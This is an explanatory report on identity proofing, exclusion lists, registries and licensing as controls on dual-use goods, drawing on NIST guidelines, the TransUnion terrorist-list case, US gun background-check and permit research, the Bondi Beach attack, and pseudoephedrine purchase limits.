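# Identity registries and exclusion lists as controls on access to dual-use technologies

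## How identity checks, registries and exclusion lists work

Identity-based access control means deciding who may obtain goods, services or knowledge by establishing who the applicant is. Governments apply it to firearms, dangerous pathogens and advanced computer chips, and some AI companies now apply it to their most capable models. In each case, a seller or licensing office checks the applicant's identity against a stored record, and the sale or permit depends on the result.

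A car sale in February 2011 shows how a business screens a customer against an exclusion list. Sergio Ramirez and his wife went to a Nissan dealership to buy a car, and the dealer ran a joint credit check on them. The salesman then told Ramirez that Nissan would not sell to him because he was on "a terrorist list". According to the US federal appeals court opinion in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (Ninth Circuit, 2020), the credit bureau TransUnion had put an alert on his report because his name resembled two names on a US Treasury list of people with whom Americans may not do business. The report gave Ramirez's birth year as 1976, one of the listed men's as 1951, and the other's as sometime in the 1960s. The salesman refused to look into the alert but agreed to sell the car to Ramirez's wife, who bought it about an hour later.

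A dual-use technology is a good, service or body of knowledge that has legitimate uses and can also cause serious harm. A registry is a maintained record of identified people or organisations, and often of what they hold or have bought. It doesn't block anyone by itself, but it can help investigators find out later who had what. An exclusion list names people or organisations that sellers must refuse, and everyone else is allowed through. The Treasury's sanctions list works this way, as do the background checks that American gun dealers run. An allow list gives access only to the approved people or organisations it names. A licence is a permission, usually for a stated activity and with conditions attached, that puts its holder on an allow list until it expires or the issuer withdraws it. The verified-access programmes of AI companies are also allow lists, because they give identified and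 approved users capabilities withheld from ordinary accounts.

The mistakes a system makes depend on whether it grants or refuses access by default. An exclusion list lets through a dangerous person whom nobody has listed, while an allow list delays an honest person whom nobody has yet approved. Many sellers combine the two through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, the required or voluntary practice of identifying customers and judging their risk before and during service.

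### From applicant to account

The digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), SP 800-63, describe in detail how to establish identity online. NIST (2025) released the final version of the fourth revision in July 2025. Federal agencies follow the guidelines, and other organisations may adopt them voluntarily. The volume on identity proofing covers only natural persons, so it offers little help to an exporter who wants to know who owns or controls a company.

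Identity proofing means establishing that an applicant is a particular real person. Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, divide it into three steps. In resolution, the provider collects documents and basic facts (name, date of birth, address, a government identifier) until they single out one person in the population it serves. In validation, it checks that the documents are genuine and that the facts agree with a trustworthy source, such as the motor vehicle department that issued a driving licence. In verification, it ties the documents to the applicant, for example by comparing a live face with the portrait on the licence or by posting a code to the address on record. Quizzes about the applicant's personal history, long a common method, no longer count as verification.

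The identity assurance level (IAL) determines how thoroughly the provider must check a person's identity. Temoshok and colleagues, who define these levels, grade identity documents as fair, strong or superior, according to how carefully the issuer checked the holder and how well others can test the document afterwards.

| Level | Session | Documents | Threats the level is meant to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
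| IAL1 | Remote or on site, with or without staff | One piece of any grade | Automated mass enrolment, invented identities, use of leaked personal data |
| IAL2 | As IAL1 | One fair and one strong piece, or two strong, or one superior | Targeted attacks, basic forgery, stolen documents, simple deception of staff or applicants |
| IAL3 | On site, with a trained agent in the room or on video at a controlled kiosk | As IAL2, plus a biometric sample that the provider keeps | Advanced forgery and theft, advanced deception, later denial by the holder |

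IAL3 requires the same documents as IAL2 but adds a trained agent and a biometric record, which make it much harder to pose as someone else. Someone who applies under their own name with their own genuine documents should pass at every level, whatever they intend to do afterwards.

Once proofing succeeds, the provider opens an account and binds a password, phone app or hardware key to it as the credential that identifies the person from then on. This step is a weak point if someone other than the person who showed the documents can collect the credential. At IAL3 the provider therefore hands over the credential during the supervised session, or compares a fresh biometric sample with the one it took at proofing. Temoshok and colleagues also require a notice to a confirmed address at every level, so that people can object if someone else has used their identity.

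At this point the provider knows who the applicant is but not whether to serve them. Temoshok and colleagues place decisions about suitability outside the scope of their guidelines. The seller makes that decision in the next step, matching, by comparing the proven identity with an exclusion list or an allow list.

Matching people to a list by name is difficult because people share names and spell them in several ways. TransUnion used an outside company's software that compared only first and last names and counted similar spellings as matches, so "Cortez" matched "Cortes". For other items on its reports, such as tax liens, TransUnion used at least one more identifier. After losing a lawsuit over an earlier false alert, it began to require an exact match of both names, which cut the false-positive rate from about 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, according to the Ninth Circuit. TransUnion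 presented no data showing that any of its matches was correct. Stricter spelling rules can also miss a listed person whose name appears in another form. Checking birth dates would have cleared Ramirez, whom TransUnion had wrongly flagged, without adding this risk, provided the date on the list was right.

Someone then has to decide whether to let the applicant through, refuse them, or hold the case for a closer look. TransUnion's letter to Ramirez explained that financial institutions must verify whether a possible match is the listed person. The salesman skipped that step, and his incentives help to explain why. A merchant who deals with a listed person risks harsh fines, while one who turns away an innocent customer loses only a sale. In this case, the merchant still made the sale. The result is a false exclusion, the refusal or delay of someone who should have been let through.

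Each time an approved user returns, the system must authenticate them, which means checking that they are the person who was approved. NIST defines three authentication assurance levels, separate from its levels for identity proofing. The lowest accepts a single factor, such as a password. The middle level requires two distinct factors. The highest also requires the user to prove possession of a cryptographic key that cannot be copied off its device, using a method that resists phishing (fake log-in pages that harvest credentials). All three levels protect against theft of credentials. NIST states that they do not protect against an account holder who chooses to share credentials, and that few technical controls can detect or prevent such sharing. This is a large gap in controls on access to dangerous technology, because a person who has been refused access would look for a willing accomplice.

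Temoshok and colleagues require a fraud programme and recommend checking how long a phone account has existed, whether the number has recently moved to a new device, and whether the pattern of transactions looks abnormal. These checks look for signs of a false or stolen identity. They don't show whether a correctly identified customer is misusing what he bought, so the seller has to watch for that separately, through purchase volumes or the content of requests.

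Revocation ends access after approval. The guidelines call for prompt suspension or termination for reasons such as a compromised account, a breach of the rules by the holder, or a legal order. These triggers don't cover a person who becomes dangerous after enrolment, unless someone reports him or the seller checks the exclusion list again. If that list changes every week, checking it only once provides little protection.

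The last stage is appeal, which went badly for Ramirez. He telephoned the Treasury, which sent him to TransUnion, where staff told him repeatedly that his report carried no alert. The bureau then posted him a copy of the report without the alert. In a separate letter, it told him that his name was a potential match but not how to dispute this. He cancelled a family holiday abroad, consulted a lawyer and wrote to the bureau, which removed the alert. According to a trial-court document, Justia's *Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC*, the company reviewed and removed the alert for each person who disputed one, although the passage may reflect the company's own account. This remedy helps only people who discover the alert and work out whom to write to. Temoshok and colleagues require appeal routes to be easy to find and use, and suspension notices to give the reason.

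The courts were not a reliable remedy for people wrongly flagged. The lawsuit against TransUnion covered 8,185 people whom the company had wrongly flagged and who had asked for their reports during about seven months of 2011, so the total number of false alerts was probably higher. A jury awarded them about $60 million, which the appeals court reduced to $40 million. In June 2021 the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four, holding that only people whom a violation had concretely harmed could seek damages in federal court, according to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. The decision overturned most of the $40 million judgment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled as terrorists by credit agency* (2021). Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote the majority opinion, observed that thousands of law-abiding Americans share a first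 and last name with someone on the list.

### Comparing faces and fingerprints

Biometrics avoid the problems with names for some tasks, depending on how many records the system searches.

In one-to-one verification, the applicant claims an identity and the system compares his face or fingerprint with the single record for that identity. A false match accepts the wrong person, and a false non-match rejects the right one. Temoshok and colleagues allow at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons and at most one false non-match in 100. If a million honest applicants each made one comparison at the second rate, 10,000 of them would fail and need another way to prove their identity. Temoshok and colleagues also require that performance for any demographic group be no more than 25 per cent worse than for the whole population.

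One-to-many search starts without a claimed identity. The system compares the applicant with every record in the database, to find out whether he is on a list or has already enrolled under another name. Each comparison is a fresh chance of error. If a database holds N records and each comparison has a false match rate f, then

expected false matches per search = N × f

With 10 million records and a false match rate of one in a million, a search on an innocent person returns about 10 false matches on average. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of returning none is about one in 22,000. The one-to-one limit of one in 10,000 would be unusable here because it would produce about 1,000 false matches per search.

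For this reason the guidelines set a separate limit for one-to-many searches, counted per search instead of per comparison. No more than one search in 1,000 may wrongly identify someone. With 10 million records, that implies a false match rate of roughly one in 10 billion per comparison, again assuming independence. A provider can get closer to that rate by requiring greater similarity for a match, but it will then miss more of the people it is looking for. Because database size matters so much, Temoshok and colleagues require tests with at least 90 per cent of the records the system will hold in operation. A trial on 100,000 records would produce about a hundredth of the false matches to expect on 10 million. The guidelines also forbid providers to refuse enrolment based on a search alone. A person must review the result first, and the guidelines give the example of twins who open separate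 accounts to show what can go wrong.

### What a list can stop

Even a very accurate matching system produces mostly false alarms when dangerous people are rare. Suppose that 1,000,000 people apply for an item, 100 of them are dangerous, and the exclusion list includes 30 of those 100. Suppose also that matching finds 95 per cent of the listed applicants and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

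| Applicants | Number | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and listed | 30 | about 28 | about 2 |
| Dangerous and unlisted | 70 | about 0 | about 70 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

The check flags about 28 dangerous applicants and about 1,000 innocent ones, and misses about 72 dangerous ones. Roughly one flag in 36 is correct. A clerk who reviews these cases will learn that flags are nearly always wrong and may start to dismiss them. If the seller instead refuses everyone who is flagged, it turns away about 35 innocent people for each dangerous one. TransUnion's figures were worse. If its reported rates are shares of everyone searched, a million harmless people would produce 50,000 false flags at 5 per cent and 5,000 at 0.5 per cent.

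The larger failure is low coverage, meaning that too small a share of dangerous actors are on the list, and better software does little to fix it. Perfect matching would stop all 30 listed applicants, one or two more than before. Doubling the list to 60 of the 100 would stop 57 with the same software. Coverage depends on police work, intelligence and record-keeping done long before anyone applies. It is very hard to measure because nobody has a full count of dangerous people to compare with the list.

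The example still flatters the check, since it assumes that every dangerous applicant turns up in person under his own name. Some will send a proxy buyer, a person or company with a clean record who obtains the item on their behalf. Others will turn to another supplier, route or substitute, which is displacement. In AI the substitute may be an open-weight model, one whose published parameters anyone can run without an account. The share of dangerous actors whom an exclusion list stops is then

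share stopped = coverage × match rate × (1 − share using a proxy buyer or another route)

With the figures above and no evasion, the result is 0.30 × 0.95 × 1, or 28.5 per cent. If half of the listed people use a proxy or go elsewhere, it falls to about 14 per cent. Because the terms are multiplied, the result cannot exceed the lowest of them, so 30 per cent coverage limits it to 30 per cent however much the other two terms improve.

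Ramirez's car is a harmless example of the last term. He and his wife were innocent, but if he had been one of the men on the list, the refusal would have delayed the household's purchase by about an hour.

The formula leaves out people who don't apply because they expect a check, so it may understate the benefit. It also uses a single evasion rate, although evasion surely varies with motive. An impulsive buyer may give up at the first refusal, while a determined actor will spend time, money or other people's identities to get past it. A control that stops many impulsive buyers but few determined actors can still have a low average evasion rate, so the average is the wrong measure for a technology with which a single success could be catastrophic.

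Under an allow list, the 70 unlisted people no longer pass by default. Each must be vetted, so the list's effectiveness depends on how often vetting recognises a dangerous applicant with no record. Harmless applicants must also wait to be vetted, and if 1 per cent of them were wrongly rejected, about 10,000 would be excluded, ten times as many as under the exclusion list. That burden may be tolerable for a few thousand specialists but impractical for a product with millions of customers.

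### Adding a second layer

When a check misses dangerous applicants, the usual response is to add another. Suppose two checks each miss 20 per cent of them. If their failures are independent, only 4 per cent (0.20 × 0.20) get past both. If both checks rely on the same document, a forgery that gets past one will also get past the other, and the pair still misses 20 per cent. The second check then adds cost and perhaps more false exclusions without improving protection.

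Most real pairs of checks fall somewhere between making independent errors and missing exactly the same people. The joint miss rate equals the first check's miss rate times the share of those misses that the second check also misses. If the first check misses 20 per cent of the people it should stop, and the second misses 60 per cent of those, the pair misses 12 per cent. Assessing a pair therefore requires the second check's miss rate among people who got past the first, which cannot be inferred from its error rate on ordinary applicants.

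Two identity checks can depend on the same original record, which is easy to overlook. Temoshok and colleagues let providers validate an applicant's details against an "authoritative" source, meaning the issuer or a service with direct access to the issuer's records, or against a "credible" one, such as a regulated data company whose information can be traced back to an authoritative source. If a seller inspects a driving licence and then queries a data company whose record came from the office that issued the licence, he has only one independent confirmation, and a fraud at that office would pass both checks. Mailed codes have a similar weakness, since family members and close associates can intercept them and may also have access to the applicant's documents.

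If one identity check misses a proxy buyer, further ones will almost certainly miss him too. He is who he claims to be, his papers are genuine and his name is on no list, so each check will correctly confirm his identity. Catching him requires checking something other than identity, such as how much he is buying, where the goods are going or what he does with them.

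## Background checks and permits for gun buyers

Licensed gun dealers in the United States check buyers against an exclusion list through the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS), which the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has run since 1998. Some states add an allow list by requiring buyers to get a permit first. Because states adopted and dropped these rules at different times, researchers can compare death rates with and without them.

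### At the dealer's counter

*Assessment of Extreme Risk Protection Order Use in California* lists the groups that federal law bars from buying or possessing guns. They include people convicted of felonies or misdemeanour domestic violence, people under domestic violence restraining orders, unlawful drug users, people with certain mental health rulings or commitments, fugitives, people unlawfully in the country, and people who have renounced US citizenship. Someone on the terrorist watchlist can pass a background check if they belong to none of these groups. Many people who harm themselves or others with guns are also outside these groups.

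The buyer shows a government photo ID and completes a federal form with his name, address, date of birth, height and weight. The dealer then contacts the FBI by phone or online. According to Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, the system searches three databases. The National Crime Information Center holds records of fugitives and protection orders, and the Interstate Identification Index covers arrests and indictments for serious crimes. The NICS Index holds other disqualifying records, such as mental health commitments. For non-citizens, the search also covers immigration records. State or local agencies run every check in 15 states and handgun checks in four more. These agencies can search local files that the FBI lacks.

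If nothing matches, the dealer gets the answer "proceed", usually within minutes. If something matches, an examiner reviews it and answers "proceed", "deny" or "delay". A delay means the examiner needs more information, such as whether an arrest led to a conviction. If three business days pass without a denial, federal law lets the dealer hand over the gun, although some states allow more time for the check. According to the Department of Justice, the examiner keeps working on the case, so a denial may come after the buyer has taken the gun home. For buyers under 21, a 2022 law allows up to ten business days if early inquiries find a possible reason to prohibit the sale.

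The system processed 25.05 million checks in 2025, down from 26.8 million in 2024 and a record 39.3 million in 2020, according to Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025*. These totals don't equal gun sales, because states also use the system to vet applicants for carry permits and recheck permit holders. When the gun industry's trade association removed those checks, the December 2025 total fell from 2.22 million to 1.59 million, SGB Online reported. Giffords reports more than 110,000 denials in 2024.

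Denied buyers rarely face prosecution. The US Government Accountability Office (2018), in *Few Individuals Denied Firearms Purchases Are Prosecuted*, counted about 112,000 federal denials in fiscal year 2017. The federal firearms bureau sent about 12,700 of them to its field offices for investigation, and by June 2018 federal prosecutors had brought 12 cases, about one for every 9,300 denials. Some states prosecute more often, but in most places a refused buyer risks little by trying another source.

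### Missing records and deliberate evasion

In April 2015 Dylann Roof tried to buy a pistol in South Carolina. Police had recently arrested him on a drug charge, and he had admitted possessing the drug, which was enough to disqualify him as an unlawful user. The FBI examiner saw the arrest but contacted the wrong local agencies, partly because the record named the wrong one. After three business days, the dealer sold Roof the gun. In June he killed nine people at a church in Charleston. The FBI's director, James Comey, later said that Roof should not have been able to buy the gun.

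Devin Kelley passed background checks and bought guns from licensed dealers, although an Air Force court-martial had convicted him in 2012 of assaulting his wife and stepson. The Air Force had never sent his fingerprints or the conviction to the FBI. In November 2017 he killed 26 people at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. In 2021 a federal judge held the government 60 per cent responsible for the deaths and injuries.

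Neither man needed a false identity or a proxy buyer. In Roof's case, an examiner knew that something was missing and ran out of time, so a longer deadline might have stopped the sale. It would not have stopped Kelley's purchase, because the search turned up no reason to look further. Only the Air Force could have prevented that error. A similar gap may have let Victor Gomes buy a pistol in California in May 2017 despite a domestic violence restraining order. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the order had apparently not reached the state databases. Gomes used the pistol to kill his ten-year-old son and himself.

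Gaps like these are common because the federal government cannot compel states to supply records. In a 2020 survey that Giffords cites, only 23 states said that at least 80 per cent of their felony charges had a final outcome on file. After the Sutherland Springs shooting, Congress required federal agencies to certify twice a year whether they were submitting their records. The three-day rule adds to the problem. From 2006 to 2015, nearly a third of denials for misdemeanour domestic violence took longer than three business days, according to federal auditors cited by Giffords. The buyers in those cases did not necessarily get guns, since a dealer may wait for an answer and a buyer may not return.

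Seth Ator, by contrast, failed a background check in Texas in 2014 but later bought a rifle from an unlicensed seller who ran no check. He killed seven people in Midland and Odessa in 2019. Because the system had already identified him correctly, stopping him would have required control over the unlicensed seller rather than more complete records.

### Where prisoners got their guns

Evasion of this kind matters beyond the few famous cases. *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes* (Mariel Alper and Lauren Glaze, 2019) reports a 2016 Bureau of Justice Statistics survey of state and federal prisoners. About 21 per cent said they had possessed a gun during the offence for which they were in prison. Of those prisoners, 43 per cent had got the gun on the street or the underground market, 25 per cent from family or friends or as a gift, 7 per cent at the scene of the crime, and 6 per cent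 by theft. Only 7 per cent had bought it from a licensed dealer under their own name.

Better matching at dealers' counters could therefore have directly affected at most about one in 14 of these prisoners. Checks may also have indirect effects. The survey took place after two decades of checks, and dealers' low share may partly reflect people who went elsewhere because they expected a refusal. Most guns on the street also began as legal retail sales, so a control that stops proxy buyers could reduce the underground supply. The survey doesn't measure how many prisoners would have bought from a dealer if there had been no checks, or how many other people never got a gun at all.

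### Effects of checks on violence

When the Brady Act took effect in 1994, it created a natural experiment by requiring 32 states to introduce background checks and waiting periods for handgun sales by dealers. The other 18 states and the District of Columbia already had similar rules. In *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act* (2000), Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook compared the two groups from 1985 to 1997. They found no significant difference in how adult homicide or overall suicide rates changed. Firearm suicides among people aged 55 and over fell by 0.92 per 100,000 more in the 32 states than in the others. Ludwig and Cook suspected that waiting periods explained this better than background checks did.

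Their comparison might miss a benefit if traffickers had been moving guns from states with lax laws to states with strict ones before 1994. The new checks would then have reduced violence in both groups of states, hiding part of the effect. The act also did not cover private sales. In *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies*, Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues (2026) report survey estimates that Americans get 28 to 43 per cent of their guns from sources other than licensed dealers.

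Several states have closed that gap with comprehensive checks, which also cover private sales. Researchers often evaluate these laws by the synthetic control method. They build an imaginary comparison state as a weighted average of states without the law, choosing weights that make it track the real state closely before the change. Then

estimated effect in a year = actual rate − (w₁ × rate in state 1 + w₂ × rate in state 2 + …)

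where the weights w₁, w₂ and so on come from the earlier years. If the match was close and nothing else changed, the gap that opens afterwards measures the law's effect.

Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues applied the synthetic control method to California, which in 1991 introduced comprehensive background checks and barred people with violent misdemeanour convictions from buying guns. Using data from 1981 to 2000 and 32 comparison states, they found no significant change in firearm homicide or suicide. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022), a review of 17 such studies, reports that the result held when they varied the comparison states.

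Charbonneau and colleagues studied more common crimes in Colorado, Delaware, Oregon, Vermont and Washington. Relative to the synthetic controls, the average change after comprehensive checks was 0.5 firearm robberies per 100,000 people (95 per cent interval −9.7 to 8.4) and 0.4 firearm assaults (−8.7 to 10.9). Both estimates are close to zero, but the study could easily have missed a useful effect. The intervals are consistent with a fall of about a third in firearm robberies or a fifth in firearm assaults, based on the average crime rates that the study's fit statistics imply.

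Many sellers may also have ignored the laws. Degli Esposti and colleagues describe studies in which the number of checks rose after the law changed in Delaware and Oregon but not in Colorado or Washington. Opponents in Washington held an "I will not comply" rally, and many county law enforcement officials in Colorado said they would not enforce the law. Where sellers didn't run the extra checks, a null result is weak evidence about what those checks would achieve.

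### Permits to purchase

Under a permit-to-purchase law, the buyer applies to a public authority, often the local police, before going to a seller. Stricter laws require the buyer to appear in person, give fingerprints and take a safety course. Fingerprints let the authority search criminal records without relying only on a name, and officials have days or weeks to find missing records. In Hawaii the permit replaces the dealer's background check, while New Jersey requires both.

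Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and their collaborators did much of the work on permit laws. They concentrated on Connecticut, which adopted handgun permits in 1995, and Missouri, which repealed its permit law in 2007. Degli Esposti and colleagues collected the synthetic control estimates.

| Change in law | Years of data | Firearm homicide | Firearm suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut adopts permits | 1984–2005 | −40% | Not estimated |
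| Connecticut adopts permits | 1981–2012 | Not estimated | −15% |
| Connecticut adopts permits | 1985–2017 | −28% | −33% |
| Missouri repeals permits | 1981–2012 | Not estimated | +16% |
| Missouri repeals permits | 1985–2017 | +47% | +24% |
| Missouri repeals permits (ages 19–24) | 1999–2018 | Not estimated | +22% |

The best argument that permit laws had a real effect is that deaths fell after adoption and rose after repeal. An unrelated trend could explain both changes only if it ran in opposite directions in the two states. In Connecticut, homicides without guns did not fall similarly, which makes a general decline in violence a less likely explanation.

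The sizes of these effects are much less certain. One study's estimate of the fall in firearm suicide under the Connecticut law is more than double another's. A conventional time-series analysis found a similar reduction in Connecticut but did not reproduce the increase in Missouri. Critics such as the economist John Lott have also objected that one Connecticut comparison gave most of the weight to Rhode Island, so swings in that small state could drive the result.

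Statistical tests offer limited reassurance. Researchers usually apply the same method to each comparison state, as if it had changed its law, and see how often a gap as large appears. With 39 comparison states, the lowest possible p-value is one in 40, or 0.025. Even a result that low cannot rule out the effect of another event in the treated state at the same time, and Missouri also widened the right to use deadly force in self-defence in 2007. *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws*, which produced the estimate for ages 19 to 24, gives another reason for caution, because it shows that suicides by other means in that age group had already risen above the synthetic comparison in 2006, before the repeal.

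Degli Esposti and colleagues call the evidence for permits compelling but note that it comes from only two states and a small group of researchers, one of whom co-authored seven of the 17 studies they reviewed. Broader comparisons also support permits. Siegel (2024), in *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, compared 48 states from 1976 to 2022 and associated permit laws with 18.3 per cent lower firearm homicide rates, but found no reduction from universal checks alone. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* reports a 32.3 per cent fall in firearm injury admissions after adoption of licensing and a 35.7 per cent rise after Missouri repealed its law.

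It is still unclear why permits would work better than checks. A proxy buyer may be willing to sign a form in a shop but not to give his fingerprints at a police station. The wait for a permit may stop an impulsive purchase, and a private seller can ask to see a permit more easily than he can arrange a check. Connecticut's law also raised the minimum age for buying a handgun from 18 to 21 and required training. The studies measure the combined effect of all the provisions, so they can't show how much fingerprinting or any other identity check contributed.

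The research organisation RAND grades the evidence in this literature as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive. The fifth and final scheduled edition of its review covers 207 studies. RAND (2026) announced greater confidence that permit laws may reduce total and firearm homicides, but it grades the evidence for permits as only limited. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that RAND finds moderate evidence that background checks on dealer sales reduce firearm homicides and that extending them to private sales reduces total homicides.

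RAND's ranking reflects the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect, so permits can rank low despite the large estimates. RAND's *Effects of Concealed-Carry Laws on Violent Crime* (2020) defines "limited" as at least one sound study with a significant result and no equally strong study that contradicts it. County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws* uses a different scale and rates the evidence for permits as strong. The Second Amendment Foundation's *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND’s gun policy report* argues that RAND is biased because Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, funds the project. The funding is a fair reason to scrutinise the methods, but a reviewer determined to promote gun control would be unlikely to give permits the second-lowest grade.

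### Bondi Beach and the limits of a licence

Australia requires every gun owner to hold a licence, and its states and territories register each gun. A shooting at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney killed 15 people on 14 December 2025. The Irish Times' *Inquiry into Bondi Beach attack and anti-Semitism recommends gun reforms* (2026) reported that Sajid Akram, whom police shot dead at the scene, held a valid licence for the guns used. His son Naveed faces 15 murder charges and a terrorism charge, and had entered no pleas by the end of April 2026. Authorities say the Islamic State group inspired the attack.

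In the Bondi Beach case, the father held the gun licence, but it was his son, Naveed, who had come to the attention of Australia's domestic intelligence agency in 2019 over his associations with Islamic State supporters, according to Mondaq's *Bondi Beach shooting Royal Commission*. A licensing check that looks only at the applicant can miss a danger in his household. It is harder to decide whether officials should refuse a father a licence because of his son's associations, since most people refused on those grounds would never have hurt anyone.

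In 2023 Australian governments agreed to link their separate records in a National Firearms Register, which they planned to complete by mid-2028. After the Bondi attack they promised to speed it up. The register should let police in one state see guns and licences in another. It would show that Akram owned the guns, which New South Wales authorities already knew, but not what he intended to do with them. It could have helped only if someone had combined the ownership data with intelligence about the household and acted on the result.

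The federal government proposed periodic licence reviews, a limit on the number of guns per owner and a citizenship requirement. The citizenship rule would have disqualified Akram, a permanent resident, but it would also exclude every other non-citizen, regardless of risk, and do nothing about dangerous citizens. Reviews would more directly address changes in risk after approval, provided that the reviewer received new information. A royal commission's interim report found that existing legal frameworks had not hindered the security agencies in preventing or responding to the attack, according to The Straits Times' *Initial Australian inquiry into Bondi Beach shooting calls for counter-terrorism reforms*. CNA's *Australian state to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026) reported that New South Wales planned to start a gun buyback in November 2026. Some parliamentarians were pushing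 to repeal the new restrictions that month, according to The Queenslander's *‘Something has failed’* (2026).

Approved buyers also vary widely in risk in less extreme cases. Among Californians who passed a check and bought a gun, those with a criminal record too minor to disqualify them had a higher risk of later arrest for firearm violence, according to *Individual, firearm, and purchasing characteristics associated with risk of firearm-related violent crime*.

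Some US states let police or courts remove guns from people who show signs of danger, even if they have no disqualifying record. Connecticut passed the first such law in 1999. Degli Esposti and colleagues report an initial 2 per cent fall in firearm suicides there, which grew to 14 per cent after the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, when seizures increased fivefold. Evidence on homicide is mixed. These laws depend on people noticing and reporting warning signs that a check at the time of purchase cannot detect.

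### The dispute over gun registries

NICS is not a gun registry, and American law limits record-keeping to prevent it from becoming one. The government must destroy the record of an approved check within 24 hours. Dealers keep the sales forms at their own premises, and Congress forbids the federal firearms bureau to centralise the forms. Giffords counts more than 60,000 such premises. To trace a gun from a crime scene, the bureau asks the manufacturer where the gun went and follows the chain of sales to the first retail buyer, but later private sales may leave no record.

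Gun-rights advocates fear that a government could use a list of gun owners to take their guns. Australia's history gives this argument some support. After a gunman killed 35 people in Tasmania in 1996, the government banned many rapid-fire weapons and collected about 650,000 guns in a compulsory buyback. Supporters reply that an elected government passed the ban openly and paid compensation, and that a synthetic control study found lower homicide rates afterwards, though not lower suicide rates. The two sides disagree partly about whether the episode was an abuse or a success, which data on deaths cannot settle.

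Privacy is a more immediate concern. In 2022 the California Department of Justice accidentally exposed personal details of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed guns. Such a leak can endanger people who bought a gun to protect themselves from a violent former partner, and show burglars where to find guns. Limiting what the registry stores and who may search it would reduce the damage but not eliminate it.

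Opponents also argue that criminals won't register. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a person for failing to register a gun if registering would have exposed him to prosecution. A registry therefore records mostly law-abiding owners. Defenders of registries answer that some of those owners later lose the right to possess guns. California compares its purchase records with new convictions and restraining orders so that officers can recover guns from people who have become ineligible.

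Deleting approval records also makes it harder to recover guns from buyers who were approved by mistake. In 2002 the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) examined six months in which the FBI could keep these records for up to 90 days. The FBI had used them to start recovering guns from 235 buyers it had wrongly approved, and next-day deletion would have prevented 228 of those attempts. This supports keeping approval records for a few months but is little evidence for or against permanent registration. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) found only inconclusive evidence on permanent registration.

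American courts have accepted gun licensing more readily than gun-rights groups hoped. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down New York's rule that applicants for carry permits must show a special need. It also indicated that states may require background checks and training under objective standards, but left room to challenge long waits and excessive fees. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld Maryland's handgun licence, which requires fingerprints and training and can take up to 30 days.

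## Purchase logs for cold medicine used to make methamphetamine

Americans have been able to buy pseudoephedrine, a nasal decongestant, without a prescription since 1976, according to Pharmacy Times' *Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 Takes Aim at Drug Crisis* (2022). By the early 2000s, it was also the main ingredient that small illegal laboratories across the United States used to make methamphetamine. Like proxy gun buyers, many of the people who bought it for those laboratories could have passed a background check. Congress limited how much any one person could buy and used identity checks to enforce the limit, rather than listing forbidden buyers.

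### Identification, a logbook and a limit

The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 became law in March 2006. It limits each purchaser to 3.6 grams a day, regardless of the number of transactions, according to *CMEA General Information*, from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The 30-day limit is nine grams. Shops must keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Customers must show a government photo ID, enter their name, address and the time of sale in a logbook, and sign it. The seller checks the name against the ID and records the product and quantity. A single package containing no more than 60 milligrams needs no entry. Mail-order sellers must confirm the buyer's identity before shipping.

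A paper logbook is a weak registry because it records only one shop's sales. A customer who reached the limit in one shop could go to the next, and police could detect this only by collecting the books by hand.

The National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx) replaces the separate books with one database. When a clerk enters the customer's ID and the product, the software adds the purchase to that customer's earlier ones in every participating state and compares the total with the legal limits. The clerk learns in less than a second whether to sell, according to testimony to the Oregon Legislature. The Washington State Department of Health notes that a clerk who fears violence may override a refusal, and that police have access to the records. The medicine's manufacturers pay for the system, which helps them keep their products on sale without a prescription. According to Equifax's *NPLEx*, 38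 states use the system to comply with their laws.

In 2011 NPLEx recorded about 15.5 million purchases in 11 states and blocked 435,406, or one for every 36 that went through, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Drug Control* (2013). Some refusals were unrelated to quantity, since states can also use the system to block buyers who are too young or have been convicted of making methamphetamine. In 2017 the system blocked 1,788,808 boxes, according to NADDI (2018), the association of drug-diversion investigators that distributes the system. Neither count measures how much drug-making the system prevented, because a blocked customer may be shopping for a sick family and a blocked drug maker may have a friend buy the medicine instead.

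Blocking sales also makes investigations harder. Indiana and Tennessee had used systems that allowed excessive sales and reported them to police, who could then seek a search warrant. After the states switched to NPLEx, police told GAO that suspects had become harder to identify because the software stopped them before they broke the limit.

### The shock of 1995

Ten years before the Act, federal action against distributors of the ingredients had a much larger effect on methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price tripled and purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent, treatment admissions by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent. Felony methamphetamine arrests halved, but property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

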